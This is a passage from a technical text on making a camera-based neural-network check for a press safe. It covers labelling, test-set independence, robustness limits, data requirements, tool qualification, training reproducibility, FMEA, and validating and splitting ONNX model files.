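The label "disc" needs a definition as exact as any limit in the code. For example, the team might decide that any object with a chip deeper than 2 mm is a reject. Labellers should not judge this from the photograph, because glare can hide the chip from them as well as from the network. It is safer to measure each object with a gauge, give it a number and only then photograph it. Without an outside measurement, the correct answer may be a matter of opinion. Doran found that one common false positive in his experiment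 with handwritten digits could be a four or a nine, depending on the labeller.

Labelling a reject as a disc is more dangerous than labelling a disc as a reject. A bracket labelled "disc" in the training set teaches the network to make a dangerous error. In the test set, the same mistake can hide such an error, because the software counts the answer as correct if the network also calls the bracket a disc. A disc labelled as a reject mostly makes the network look worse than it is or become more cautious than it should be.

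Label errors that seem rare can outnumber the errors the team wants to measure. If 0.5% of the 20,000 labels are wrong, 100 photographs are mislabelled, whereas a good network might falsely confirm only ten objects. TR 5469 names incorrect labels among the main causes of errors in learning, but sets no tolerable rate. The press team could require a second person to remeasure a random sample of the objects, and could reject the whole batch if any object in the sample is wrongly labelled "disc".

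### Acceptance criteria and an independent test set

Clause 9.3.3 contains four questions about data, each of which the team can turn into a criterion that a reviewer can pass or fail.

| Question in TR 5469, condensed | Possible criterion for the press |
|---|---|
| Does every hazardous scenario have data? | All ten kinds of wrong object appear in the training and test sets |
| Do the test data cover all reasonable variations? | Every valid pair of values appears in at least 20 test photographs |
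| Are there enough data, and are they diverse enough? | The test set has at least 50 separate objects of each kind, photographed on at least ten days |
| Are results stable under changes that leave the object in the same class? | The answer stays the same when the object moves 2 mm or the lamp dims by 5% |

The numbers 20 and 50 are placeholders. The team has to derive the actual numbers statistically from the error rate it wants to demonstrate. If it cannot collect enough data for a case, Annex C allows it to relax the coverage standard, provided it checks that case individually in system tests and records the result.

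Two of the aims in Annex C conflict. Full coverage requires many photographs of rare situations, but developers with middle-level requirements should also check that the data follow the distribution expected in use. A test set with as many forgotten spanners as square blanks gives a misleading overall error rate if blanks are a hundred times more common on the real line. The team can keep two test sets, one for coverage and one that matches the workplace, or weight the results for each kind of object by how often it arrives.

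The test set also has to be independent of the training set, and a random split of the photographs doesn't achieve this. Suppose the team takes 40 photographs of every object and holds back a random 30% of all the photographs for testing. The chance that all 40 photographs of a given object end up in the same set is less than one in a million. Almost every object in the test set would therefore also appear in the training set, and the network could score well by recognising the scratches on individual objects. The team should split by object instead, and reserve the photographs from some whole days, and if possible from a second camera, for testing only.

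*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) reports such leakage in two well-known public collections of driving data, nuScenes and Argoverse 2, whose training and test sets often cover the same places. When researchers separated the sets by location, the scores of systems that draw road maps from sensor data dropped significantly. The paper also describes a tool that looks for leaks by comparing images for similarity. On the press, where every photograph has the same background, such a tool would probably have to compare only the part of the image that shows the object.

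TR 5469 suggests that a separate team or organisation could carry out the tests, so that the testers are independent too. This also discourages a common mistake, in which developers retrain the network to remove the test failures and then report its new score on the same photographs. Those photographs have by then influenced the training, so the team needs a new test set.

### What a person can still recognise

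The stability criterion does not specify how large a change the network should tolerate. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) bases the limit on human vision: a change to an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the network's either.

To compare changes as different as blur and frost, they first needed a common scale. They used *visual information fidelity* (VIF), an established estimate of how much of an image's quality remains after a change, and defined the visual change as 1 − VIF. Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, count as zero. To choose realistic changes, they worked from CV-HAZOP, a checklist of hazards in computer vision. Of 50 image transformations in existing software, 45 corresponded to hazards on the list, and 31 of these could vary continuously. They tested eight transformations.

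About 2,000 people took part through Amazon's crowdsourcing site. Each image appeared for 0.2 seconds, and the participant decided whether it contained a car. Nobody saw two versions of the same picture, and five people judged each one. The main experiment used images from the public ImageNet collection and produced 80,000 judgements, half of them on unaltered images. Hu and colleagues sorted the results by visual change and looked for the point where human performance dropped significantly.

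They did this for two measures, each of which leads to a requirement. *Correctness-preservation* means that the network is at least as accurate on images altered within the human limit as on the originals. *Prediction-preservation*, which needs no labels, means that on those altered images the network keeps its original answer at least as often as it does when the change is minimal.

| Change to the image | Limit for correct answers | Limit for unchanged answers |
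|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| JPEG compression | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Frost | 0.84 | 0.91 |
| Shift in red, green and blue | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Contrast | 0.77 | 0.28 |
| Colour jitter | 0.48 | 0.48 |

The gap for contrast shows why the two measures are separate. People's overall accuracy held until 0.77, but their answers to individual images began to change at 0.28. Similarly, one network ranked second of seven for accuracy under JPEG compression but last for keeping its answers the same.

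None of the 13 pre-trained networks met the requirements with 95% confidence, but the test is very strict. It adds 1.645 times the standard deviation of the estimated accuracy loss to the estimate itself, and requires a total of zero or less. Even a network with no measured loss would fail if the standard deviation were positive. ResNet50 failed under Gaussian noise with a loss of 0.45 percentage points and a standard deviation of 0.61. Some of the larger losses are more informative, such as one network's fall from 99.4% to 91.3% accuracy when the contrast changed on another collection, the small images of CIFAR-10. A press team using this method could allow a small stated loss, such as 0.1 percentage points, and collect enough images to show that the network stays within it.

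The team would also need its own human trial, because the limits apply only to one task and one kind of image. For brightness, the limit for correct answers was 0.87 on ImageNet but 0.78 on CIFAR-10. People who see a photograph for 0.2 seconds may not notice a 2 mm chip, so they would be a poor benchmark for that hazard. Both requirements are also relative to performance on clean photographs, so a network that falsely confirms 5% of brackets in both clean and dirty photographs passes, provided its other answers hold up as well. The method can show how far performance should hold as conditions get worse, but the team has to set the acceptable rate of dangerous errors separately.

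### Bias, tampering and small perturbations

Public image collections have known faults. Doran mentions offensive categories in ImageNet and face recognition systems that misclassified people from minorities because white faces dominated the data. He expects industrial developers to make limited use of such collections and often to generate artificial images. Simulated images have exact labels and can cover rare combinations, but the team has to show that the simulated steel, oil and glare look enough like the real ones.

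A private data set can be biased in less obvious ways. If the press team photographs all the discs on Monday and all the brackets on Tuesday under a different lamp, the network may learn to tell the parts apart by their lighting. Every bracket would have the right label, and a test set from the same two days would not reveal the fault. For high-level requirements, Annex C of TR 5469 suggests looking for correlations with features outside the team's own list of attributes, which could reveal this bias.

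An attacker could introduce the same faults deliberately by changing labels, or by adding or removing images of one class. In 2022, Doran knew of no public data set with even primitive protection against this. A signed release containing checksums for every photograph and label would let the press team detect later changes. The checksums would not reveal a photograph mislabelled before the release was signed, so TR 5469 also calls for a review of the data's sources and collection methods.

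Perturbations are harder to find by inspection, because they can be too small for people to see. Doran lists three uses for them: corrupting the training, causing a wrong classification, and discovering enough about a model to steal it. The sum inside a single unit shows how tiny changes can have a large effect. Take a unit with 150,000 inputs, roughly the number of values in a small colour photograph, and weights of either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker changes every input by 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. The total moves by

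150,000 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9.

If the steps go up and down at random, they mostly cancel, and the typical change is about 0.015. Real networks spread the sum over many units and layers, but small coordinated changes can accumulate there too. Tests with random camera noise therefore reveal little about deliberate perturbations. TR 5469 suggests searching for deliberately perturbed inputs during testing, and choosing a smaller model when it meets the other objectives, because large models can be too sensitive.

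### Data requirements for road vehicles

The car industry has gone further in treating data as a safety artefact. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI safety in road vehicles, came out in late 2024, according to Embedded Computing Design's *ISO 8800 Is Coming to Your Next Platform Program* (2026). Its approach is easy to apply to presses, although the specification does not cover them.

The specification defines a separate V-model for data. Abbaspour and colleagues describe its stages as requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance, with safety analyses during the first three. One such analysis is HAZOP, in which engineers apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to a plan. For the press, "no" might help an engineer notice that the plan has no photographs from the night shift. Developers also check nine properties of the data: accuracy, completeness,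 correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality, traceability and verifiability. Temporality concerns whether data have become outdated, for example because photographs of last year's steel no longer resemble this year's.

According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800 particularly emphasizes linking each AI safety requirement to its data requirements in both directions. For the press, a reviewer could trace the ban on confirming chipped discs to the photographs of chipped discs, or trace a photograph back to the requirement behind it. These links restore some of the traceability that the weights lack, but they extend only as far as the data set.

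Examples from Abbaspour and colleagues show how much depends on the wording of a data requirement. One requires at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A set of 11,000 images with only 9,500 annotated rightly fails, but 10,000 nearly identical annotated images would pass. Another requires pedestrian images with no more than 70% of the person hidden. An image at 70.1% fails, but a data set in which every pedestrian is in full view passes. To ensure that the network trains on partly hidden pedestrians, the requirement would need to set a minimum number of images at each level of occlusion.

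They also checked the documentation of public driving datasets against the nine properties. KITTI, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset all had explicit evidence for correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence for accuracy, completeness and representativeness. nuScenes and Waymo had no evidence for independence. They reviewed the documents rather than the images, but an assessor also depends on the documents.

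The specification doesn't derive the error rate that the data must support. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for assuming that developers have already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. A press team also has to set such targets before it can say how many photographs it needs.

### Conditions nobody listed

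Every coverage figure is the share of combinations on the team's own list that the data includes. Suppose the supplier starts delivering parts under a clear plastic film, and the film on a square blank reflects the round lamp as a bright circle. The test set still has 100% pair-wise coverage, because "film" was not on the list of conditions. An audit of the data against the requirements would find nothing missing.

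Teams can extend their lists with guide words, checklists such as CV-HAZOP, accident records and operators' experience. TR 5469 also relies on physical tests to uncover hazards that the analysis missed, and on monitoring in service. In a trial on the real press, the team might discover the film within a week, but they would miss it if it only arrived with a packaging change a month later. The team can't learn from any of these methods how many conditions are still missing. To guard against unexpected objects, the press needs protection that doesn't depend on the photographs, such as a direct measurement of the object's outline before the ram moves.

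## Training with tools that are not qualified

Once the press team has approved its photographs, a training framework uses them to compute the network's weights. The two best-known frameworks, PyTorch and TensorFlow, are large open-source libraries. They do not run in the press, so IEC 61508 classes them as *offline support tools*, like compilers and test programs. A fault in one of them can still affect the press through the files it writes.

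### Three classes of tool

IEC 61508-3 classifies offline tools by what an error in the tool could do. EL-Sayed (2024) gives examples of each class in *IEC 61508*, a talk on tool qualification.

| Class | Effect of an error in the tool | Example | What developers must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | None on the executable code or its data | Text editor | Reasons for choosing the tool |
| T2 | Can leave a defect undetected, but cannot create one | Test coverage tool | Also a specification of how the tool behaves |
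| T3 | Can create a defect in the executable code or its data | Optimising compiler | Also evidence that the tool conforms to its specification |

According to AbsInt, a vendor of code-analysis tools, the evidence for a T3 tool can come from a history of successful use or from validation (documented tests of the tool). Developers have to requalify each new version.

The T3 definition covers data as well as code, and a network's weights are data in the finished program. A training framework writes the weights, so it is T3, just as a compiler is T3 because it writes the machine code. A model converter, which rewrites a trained network in another file format, is also T3 because it could drop a layer or round a weight wrongly. The script that scores the network on the test photographs is T2 because an error in it can hide a fault in the network but cannot introduce one.

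The labelling tool is harder to classify. If it stores a wrong label for a training photograph, the error can change the weights, which points to T3. For test photographs, the same error can only hide a fault, which points to T2. The case for T1 is weaker. It rests on comparing the tool to a text editor, which is T1 even though the source code typed into it ends up in the product. Programmers reread source code in reviews, but nobody rereads 20,000 labels unless the team plans for it. The comparison doesn't hold at all if the tool proposes labels itself.

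Annex A of TR 5469, in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, says that using certified tools is difficult for AI because developers typically use off-the-shelf software. It treats training a model and preparing it for use as separate steps. It names TensorFlow for the first and TensorRT, an Nvidia converter that it describes as certified, for the second. Certifying the converter helps only with the second step, because a converter that works correctly will still preserve any errors in the trained weights.

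### Qualify the tool, or check what it produces

*Test tool qualification for functional safety*, a guide from the test tool vendor LDRA, describes qualification as a way to make the risk from tool errors acceptably low. Developers can do this either by ensuring that the tool makes few errors or by ensuring that its errors cannot affect safety.

One approach is to gather evidence about the tool itself. Ansys' *Tool Qualification Kit* describes this for medini analyze, a safety-analysis program with a T2 certificate. Ansys also supplies tests that customers can use to confirm that the program behaves as specified on their own computers.

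The other option is to leave the tool unqualified and check everything it produces with a small program that developers can qualify. This works well when a right answer is easier to check than to find. For example, a fast program for sorting a million part numbers may be complicated, but its checker only has to confirm that each number is at least as large as the one before and that no number has been added or lost. A checker that only reads the file and reports a result is T2. If it also writes the file for the next step, as Veljanovska and Doran's architecture validator does, it becomes T3.

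PyTorch and TensorFlow push developers towards the second strategy. A compiler can be checked against a language definition, but a framework's documentation can only define what each operation computes, not which weights training should produce. The frameworks are also very large, and much of their arithmetic runs in a GPU maker's libraries and drivers, which the team would have to qualify too. New versions appear several times a year. A team should probably freeze one version for the life of the press, but it will then miss later corrections.

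Widespread use of a tool is weaker evidence of its reliability than it looks. CASS (2023), the 61508 Association's guide for assessors, sets conditions for "proven in use" arguments about software inside a safety function. Past use has to resemble the intended use, anyone who pools operating hours from several versions has to justify the pooling numerically, and developers have to allow for faults that users never report. These conditions do not apply directly to tools, but the last is especially relevant to training frameworks, because a bug that makes a network slightly worse looks like an ordinary disappointing training run, and few users would recognise it as a bug.

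In 2022, Doran expected any modelling software in a functional safety setting to need qualification. By 2025, Veljanovska and Doran had exempted the training framework because qualification takes so much time and money, and relied on checking its output instead.

The next edition of the standard may give this strategy formal credit. EL-Sayed criticises the 2010 edition because it does not scale tool qualification with the SIL and does not require a risk assessment of the tool. IEC's 2025 draft of the software requirements adds a normative annex on confidence in tools. In EL-Sayed's summary of the new scheme, the required confidence depends on the kind of tool, its impact on functional safety and where developers would catch its errors. For tools that generate or transform something automatically, such as a training framework, the minimum levels are:

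| Safety impact | Errors caught in the tool's own input or output | Errors caught in data derived from it | Errors not caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | None | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

At confidence level 2, the scheme highly recommends evidence from the tool's history of use. At level 3, it highly recommends the tool's own specifications and verification records, which an outside user of PyTorch would have great difficulty supplying. The press team therefore has a strong incentive to aim for the left-hand column, but it can claim that column only for errors that its checks would catch.

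### What a small program can check in the weights

A short program can confirm that a weight file has the right number of values, that every value is finite and within a stated range, and that any weights the designers fixed in advance are unchanged. It can also recompute the loss on the training photographs with its own plain arithmetic. If the result differs from the loss the framework reported, the framework or the file is faulty.

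These checks cannot establish that the weights are right. The sorting checker works because "sorted" has a complete definition, and no such definition exists for a good set of weights. For configuration data in general, CASS expects developers to state the permitted ranges and authorised combinations of parameters. An engineer could do this for the limit and delay of a temperature cut-out. Developers could state a range for each of AlexNet's roughly 60 million weights, but they could not list the authorised combinations.

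The rest of the evidence has to come from tests on photographs, which give error rates rather than proof. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) makes a similar distinction for engineering work that AI systems produce. It accepts a result through a deterministic verifier if one is available, a calibrated statistical gate if not, and an authorised person's judgement if neither is available. Trained weights need both the verifier and the statistical gate, because a verifier can check the structure of the weights file but only a statistical gate can check the network's behaviour.

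The case for qualifying the framework is also weaker because even a faultless framework can produce a network that confirms bent brackets. The team needs strong tests anyway, and those tests apply equally to weights from a faulty framework. However, no test set contains every condition, and for the missing ones the team relies partly on how it built the network. If the framework skipped 5,000 photographs taken in dim light without reporting it, an audit of the training set would still find them, although the network never learned from them. The team therefore has to check which photographs the framework actually used, as well as test the trained network.

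### Why two training runs differ

Another check is to repeat the training run. If the second weight file matches the first bit for bit, an assessor can confirm that the first came from the declared photographs and program and that nobody altered it afterwards. The weights could still be wrong, because a bug in the framework will usually recur in the second run. Using a different framework would avoid this problem, but two correct frameworks can produce different weights, so a mismatch would not show that either has a bug.

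Random numbers are the most obvious obstacle to repeating a training run exactly. Training software uses them to choose the starting weights, to decide which photographs to hold back and to shuffle the others before each pass. Some methods use more, such as *dropout*, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it does not depend too heavily on single units. A formula generates the numbers from a *seed*, and the same seed gives the same sequence. A team may have to fix several seeds, because the programming language, the framework and each process that loads images can have separate generators.

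The order of the data matters because the software adjusts the weights after each small batch of photographs. Suppose a single weight starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each target in turn. If the targets are 1 and then 0, the weight moves to 0.5 and then back to 0.25. If they are 0 and then 1, it ends at 0.5. If the software averaged both targets before moving the weight, the result would be 0.25 in either order.

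Even with fixed seeds and a fixed data order, training on a GPU may not give the same result twice. Some GPU routines split long sums among parallel threads and add the partial sums in whatever order the threads finish, which can vary from run to run. The order can change the answer because computers round intermediate results. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100 million are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 100,000,000 afterwards gives 0. Subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. The differences usually start in the last digits, but they can grow over thousands of training steps because each step builds on the previous one. PyTorch and TensorFlow have settings that select deterministic routines, which are often slower.

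A different model of GPU, or a new version of the framework, a GPU library or a driver, may group the terms of a sum differently or draw random numbers in another sequence. To be able to repeat a run years later, the team has to archive the whole software environment along with the photographs and seeds, and may need to keep a working computer of the same type. CASS already has a similar requirement for software elements that a supplier releases as source code. The element's safety manual must list the version numbers of all T3 tools used to build it.

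### The experiments on handwritten digits

Two papers from ZHAW, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences, appear to disagree about the effect of randomised training. Both used the MNIST digits.

In *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, Doran and Reif (2020) worked with networks from FINN, a library from the chip maker Xilinx. These networks use only one or two bits for each weight and intermediate value. Doran and Reif gave a trained network the same image 10,000 times and got the same result every time. They then changed the order of the training images and reported that this did not affect the output. They did not say whether "output" meant the weights, the answers to individual images or the overall score.

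Doran's 2022 experiment, in which two networks had similar recognition rates but different false positives, also used Xilinx software. The software chose the training images at random and shuffled them, and Doran called the resulting model practically irreproducible.

The simplest explanation is that the two papers compared different things. If Doran and Reif compared overall scores, their result is consistent with the later one, where scores also hardly changed. The experiments also differed. Doran and Reif changed only the order, whereas the random selection in 2022 could give each network different images to learn from. Doran also used two similar platforms rather than one. The choice of images can matter, since when Doran and Reif trained two copies of one network on different halves of the data, the copies misclassified 58 and 44 of the 10,000 test images.

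One-bit weights may have hidden small differences in 2020. Training software for binary networks typically stores a more precise number for each weight, and the bit changes only when that number crosses zero. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Doran also describes his 2022 models as binary.

Some of the 2020 results support the later finding that networks with similar scores can make different errors. Two convolutional networks that differed only in the precision of their intermediate values got 42 and 49 test images wrong, but gave the same wrong answer on only 21. Veljanovska and Doran built and trained a network directly in ONNX, an open file format for networks, and found no significant difference in accuracy from training it in TensorFlow. Similar accuracy doesn't show that the two versions make the same errors, so a press team would also need to know which wrong objects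 each version confirms.

Neither digit experiment isolates a cause. To isolate one, the press team could first repeat a run with everything fixed and compare the weight files byte by byte. It could then change the seed, the order, the selection of photographs and the library version one at a time, and list the false confirmations after each run. The results would also help the team judge later modifications. If changing the seed alone makes the number of false confirmations vary between 6 and 14, a fall from 12 to 9 after the team adds new photographs may be due to chance.

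### A fixed filter that changed

In some designs, engineers know exactly what certain weights should be. In *Hybrid Convolutional Neural Networks with Reliability Guarantee*, Doran and Veljanovska (2024) wanted one of the 96 filters in AlexNet's first layer to be a Sobel edge detector, so that a trusted function could use its output to check an object's shape. They trained the network on German traffic signs and used TensorFlow's option to freeze the filter, but its values still changed slightly after every epoch (a full pass through the data) or batch.

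They tentatively suggest that the changes reflect the balance of values reaching the next stage of the network. Another possible cause is *weight decay*, a common option that shrinks weights a little at every step. Frameworks usually freeze whole blocks of weights, so freezing one filter out of 96 may need a workaround that stops the loss from changing the filter but lets the decay continue. With a step size of 0.01 and a decay factor of 0.0005, a weight of 2 would shrink to 1.99999 after one step and to about 1.90 after 10,000.

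The change could not be detected from accuracy, which was unaffected whether Doran and Veljanovska inserted the Sobel filter after training or set it beforehand and restored it after every epoch or batch. Comparing the filter's values exactly with the intended ones would reveal the drift, because there are only 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 values and the engineers know them all. Checking only the network's structure would miss it, since training is supposed to change weights.

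On the press, the team should restore the filter at the end of training and compare every value with the design before running the final tests. The team should also test which filter to replace, because accuracy varied substantially when Doran and Veljanovska put the Sobel filter in each of the 96 positions in turn.

### Failure analysis of the training process

The press team can search for such problems systematically with *failure modes and effects analysis* (FMEA). Engineers take each part of a system in turn, ask how it could fail and trace the consequences. In *process FMEA*, the parts are steps of work. Clause 11.5.3 of TR 5469 describes using process FMEA to find and eliminate sources of bias and limitation in offline training. The clause is very short and has no worked example, but the preceding clause suggests guide words for finding failures and lists the data sets, the model and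 the learning process among the places to look.

One row for the press, based on the skipped photographs, might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step | Load the training photographs |
| Intended result | Every approved photograph enters each pass once |
| Failure mode (guide word "less") | The loader skips some photographs |
| Cause | A new library version cannot read the night camera's files, and logs a warning instead of stopping |
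| Effect on the network | It learns nothing from wrong objects in dim light |
| Effect on the press | At night, the network may confirm a bent bracket, and the ram descends |
| Existing control | The score on the test set |
| Weakness of the control | The scoring script uses the same loader and skips the same kind of file |
| Action | A separate program compares the photographs loaded in each pass with the approved list, and stops training if any are missing |

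Teams often rate severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiply the ratings. If this row scores 9 × 4 × 8 = 288, and the separate program lowers the difficulty of detection to 2, the product falls to 72. The ratings are judgements that help a team decide which rows to deal with first. They are not failure rates, so the team cannot compare them with SIL targets.

Another row could cover training on rented computers, where the risk of tampering is higher according to TR 5469. An attacker could alter the training data so that the network passes the team's ordinary tests but contains a dormant fault. TR 5469 suggests lightly retraining the network on protected local data. This changes the weights, so the team would have to test the network again. If the team can repeat the original run bit for bit on its own computers, from its own copy of the photographs, it can detect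 such tampering by comparing the two weight files.

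## Checking and splitting the model file

After training, the press team has a file of weights from an unqualified framework. Before installing it, the team must check that training changed only the weights, and must also separate the small part of the network that has to run dependably from the rest. Doran and Veljanovska (2024), in *An Early-Stage Workflow Proposal for the Generation of Safe and Dependable AI Classifiers*, proposed a workflow of five files and a few small tools for both jobs. They knew of no earlier publication on such a workflow for deep networks. Veljanovska and Doran (2025) described the checking tools in more detail.

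### The ONNX format

All five files use Open Neural Network Exchange (ONNX), an open format that describes a network as a graph of operators with their weights. According to the ONNX specification, a file contains a *model*, which consists of version numbers, optional metadata and a graph. The graph is an ordered list of *nodes*. Each node calls one operator, such as convolution, and names its input and output *tensors*, which are arrays of numbers. Two nodes are connected if an output of one has the same name as an input of the other. Fixed settings are called *attributes*, and the trained weights are stored as *initializers*.

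AlexNet's first layer, for example, is a single node:

| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Operator | Convolution |
| Input | 1 × 3 × 227 × 227 (one photograph, three colours, 227 by 227 pixels) |
| Weights (initializer) | 96 × 3 × 11 × 11 |
| Stride, the step between kernel positions (attribute) | 4 |
| Padding, the blank border around the image (attribute) | 0 |
| Output | 1 × 96 × 55 × 55 |

The output is 55 values wide because an 11-pixel kernel that moves four pixels at a time can take (227 − 11)/4 + 1 = 55 positions across a 227-pixel input. The whole network has about two dozen nodes, so an engineer can check them against a design document by hand, which nobody could do for the 60 million weights.

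Doran and Veljanovska wanted a format that did not depend on PyTorch or TensorFlow. They chose ONNX because a relatively neutral organisation supports it and because it seemed easy to extend.

### Five files and three tools

| File | Contents | Who or what writes it |
|---|---|---|
| A | The network as designed, before training | The developers |
| B | The network with trained weights | An unqualified training tool |
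| C | The trained network, marked as validated | The first architecture validator |
| D | The part for dependable execution | The partitioner |
| E | The part for ordinary execution | The partitioner |

The first architecture validator compares B with A. The second checks that D and E together still form the intended network. The developers would have to qualify both validators and the partitioner, but not the training tool. Doran and Veljanovska accept weights from an unqualified source because safety in their design depends on a simple runtime check of the network's answer rather than on the network itself.

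The team keeps the tools few and small to limit the cost of qualification, because a tool must be qualified again after any update beyond a certain complexity. A program that only compares graphs can stay the same until the team adopts a new version of ONNX.

In the 2025 version, the developers build and train the network directly as an ONNX model. This avoids a conversion from TensorFlow, so they can trace a layer under the same description from the first design to the press.

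Aviation is developing a similar intermediate document. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Airbus Helicopters and the French research centre ONERA, discusses ED-324, which was then still a draft standard for machine learning in aircraft. The draft arranges development in a W, with one V for designing and training the model and another for implementing it. A "machine learning model description" connects the two. The description must define the network unambiguously and leave out training matters such as the loss function. File C could serve as this description. Since version 7 of its file structure, ONNX has allowed a model to carry training information, so the press team should remove any such information before it approves C.

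### The check after training

The first validator works in these steps:

1. Read file A and treat it as the reference.
2. Extract its layers, the connections between their inputs and outputs, the settings that training must not change, and the overall topology.
3. Write this information into a report that a person can read.
4. Read file B and extract the same information.
5. Compare the two.
6. If anything differs, list the inconsistencies in an error report.
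7. If nothing differs, write file C, which contains the trained network and metadata recording that it passed.

Suppose the training tool changes the padding in AlexNet's first layer from 0 to 2 when it saves the file. The layer's output becomes (227 + 4 − 11)/4 + 1 = 56 values wide instead of 55. The next layer that changes the size is a pooling layer, which keeps the largest value in each three-by-three window and moves the window two steps at a time. It reduces a width of either 55 or 56 to 27, so every later layer receives an array of the expected size. The network runs without an error message, but its first kernels are applied to slightly different parts of the photograph. The validator detects the change because the padding in B differs from the padding in A.

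Such mistakes are common. *TorchLean* (2026), a project that formalises neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, cites studies of deep-learning bugs that traced many failures to wrong tensor shapes, padding conventions, data layouts or number formats. A structural comparison can find these faults if they show up in the graph.

The validator cannot find a fault in the weights. Suppose the team wants the first of the 96 filters to be a Sobel kernel for vertical edges, but file B contains the same kernel turned by 90°. The filter still has 363 values and the same connections, so the validator writes file C. On the press, the trusted shape check then receives an edge map that largely lacks the left and right sides of the workpiece. The accuracy score may not reveal the fault either, as with the filter that drifted during training, so the team would need to compare the 363 values with the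 design.

A training tool would pass this step even if it returned the arbitrary starting weights unchanged or had trained on the wrong photographs. Veljanovska and Doran's claim that the step ensures the validity of the training process is therefore too strong.

They also don't explain how the validator decides that two layers correspond. In ONNX, node names are optional, the order of the initializers doesn't matter, and a graph's nodes can often be listed in several valid orders. A line-by-line comparison would therefore report harmless differences, so the validator has to match nodes by their operators and connections. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) describes a language in which engineers state properties for software to prove about networks. The language needs a similar comparison because engineers can declare two networks *isomorphic*, a graph theory term for structures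 that match one for one. It leaves the exact test to a separate formal description of each ONNX version.

Some differences are also intentional. AlexNet uses dropout in training, and export tools usually remove it from the saved network because it has no effect during inference. A strict validator would therefore reject a correct file B. The team could exclude dropout from the comparison, but the validator would then no longer detect if dropout was missing by mistake or still active.

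Valot and colleagues always had to adjust their exported ONNX files because the programs that turned them into C code supported only some operators. If the press team adjusted file C in this way, the record of the successful check would no longer apply, so it is better to find out which operators the code generator supports before designing file A.

### Splitting AlexNet

The partitioner reads file C, a file of reliability attributes, and instructions for dividing the model. Dependable execution is slower because it repeats the arithmetic, so the partitioner puts only what the runtime check needs into the dependable part. Doran and Veljanovska consider a single convolution kernel the smallest piece worth separating.

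In the AlexNet example, this is the Sobel filter in the first of the 96 positions. Its edge map goes to both the shape check and the rest of the network. The filter produces 55 × 55 = 3,025 values, each from 363 multiplications. That is about 1.1 million multiplications per photograph, out of about 105 million for the whole layer.

ONNX stores all 96 filters in one node, so labelling the layer "dependable" or "ordinary" isn't enough and the partitioner has to divide the node itself. The two papers do not show the resulting files, but they could look like this:

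| File | Operation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| D | Convolution with the Sobel filter, weights 1 × 3 × 11 × 11 | Edge map, 1 × 1 × 55 × 55 |
| E | Convolution with the other filters, weights 95 × 3 × 11 × 11 | 95 maps, 1 × 95 × 55 × 55 |
| E | Join the edge map from D to these maps | 96 maps, 1 × 96 × 55 × 55 |
| E | All remaining layers of AlexNet | One score per class |

The second validator then works backwards from the parts to the whole:

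1. Merge the contents of D and E into one report, following the attributes used for the split.
2. Check that the connections between layers still line up across the two files.
3. Rebuild the complete model from the metadata in each layer, which record where the partitioner put it.
4. Compare the rebuilt structure with the trained model from before the split.
5. Identify the added safety functions, such as redundant layers or a link to an external check, and document them.
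6. If the split introduced an unauthorised change, report the discrepancy. Otherwise, pass on the validated files.

If the partitioner puts the edge map last instead of first when it joins the maps, all 96 are in the wrong place, and the second layer multiplies each by weights meant for another. The array still measures 1 × 96 × 55 × 55, so the network runs but gives poor answers. A validator that compares the order of inputs would catch this error.

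The validator would miss a mistake in the directions because it uses the same directions to rebuild the model. If an engineer writes "filter 2" where the design has "filter 1", the partitioner moves the wrong filter into file D and the validator finds nothing wrong. The file of directions is short, and a second engineer should check it against the design.

The published description covers only structural comparison, which is unnecessarily weak at this step. Splitting, unlike training, should not change the weights, so the validator could require every weight in D and E to match the corresponding weight in C bit for bit. This check would take seconds and would detect a lost or corrupted filter anywhere in the network. The team might then not need to qualify the partitioner, for the same reason it does not need to qualify the training framework.

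The team should also run its final tests on D and E together instead of on C. Roy and colleagues criticise a similar habit in neural network verification. Existing tools often accept only one network, so engineers merge several ONNX files before the proof, and the file they verify then differs from the files they deploy.

### The move to Python and the missing qualification

In 2024, Doran and Veljanovska were finishing the design of prototypes for the architecture validator and the partitioner. They planned to use a language that makes code easy to inspect and prove correct, and thought Scheme, a small dialect of Lisp, would be suitable. In 2025, they reported implementing the two validators in Python. They do not explain the change, although they praise Python's testing tools. Their coding rules exclude unbounded recursion and deep nesting, which would make the programs harder to trace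 and test.

Python makes the validators easier to write and maintain, but an assessor also has to consider the Python interpreter and the library that reads ONNX files, because a fault in either could hide a difference between A and B. According to the library's security assurance case, ONNX (2026), its model checker works on a best-effort basis, so an accepted file may still contain nodes that break the specification. Loading a file does not run the checker automatically. The library also keeps any data fields it does not recognise, and a validator that compares only the known fields would miss them. The team could write a second reader in another language and compare the two reports.

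Veljanovska and Doran do not report qualifying any tool. They name no target SIL and give no results from running the validators on faulty files, although their test plan includes generating example files. A simple, useful experiment would be to make a few hundred altered copies of file B, each with one changed setting, missing layer or swapped connection, and count how many the validator rejects. They also do not say whether they have built the partitioner, and neither paper specifies the format of its attribute file. In 2024 it was still undecided whether the runtime check should be part of the ONNX files. The 2025 paper mentions external validation functions in the second validator's report but does not settle the question.

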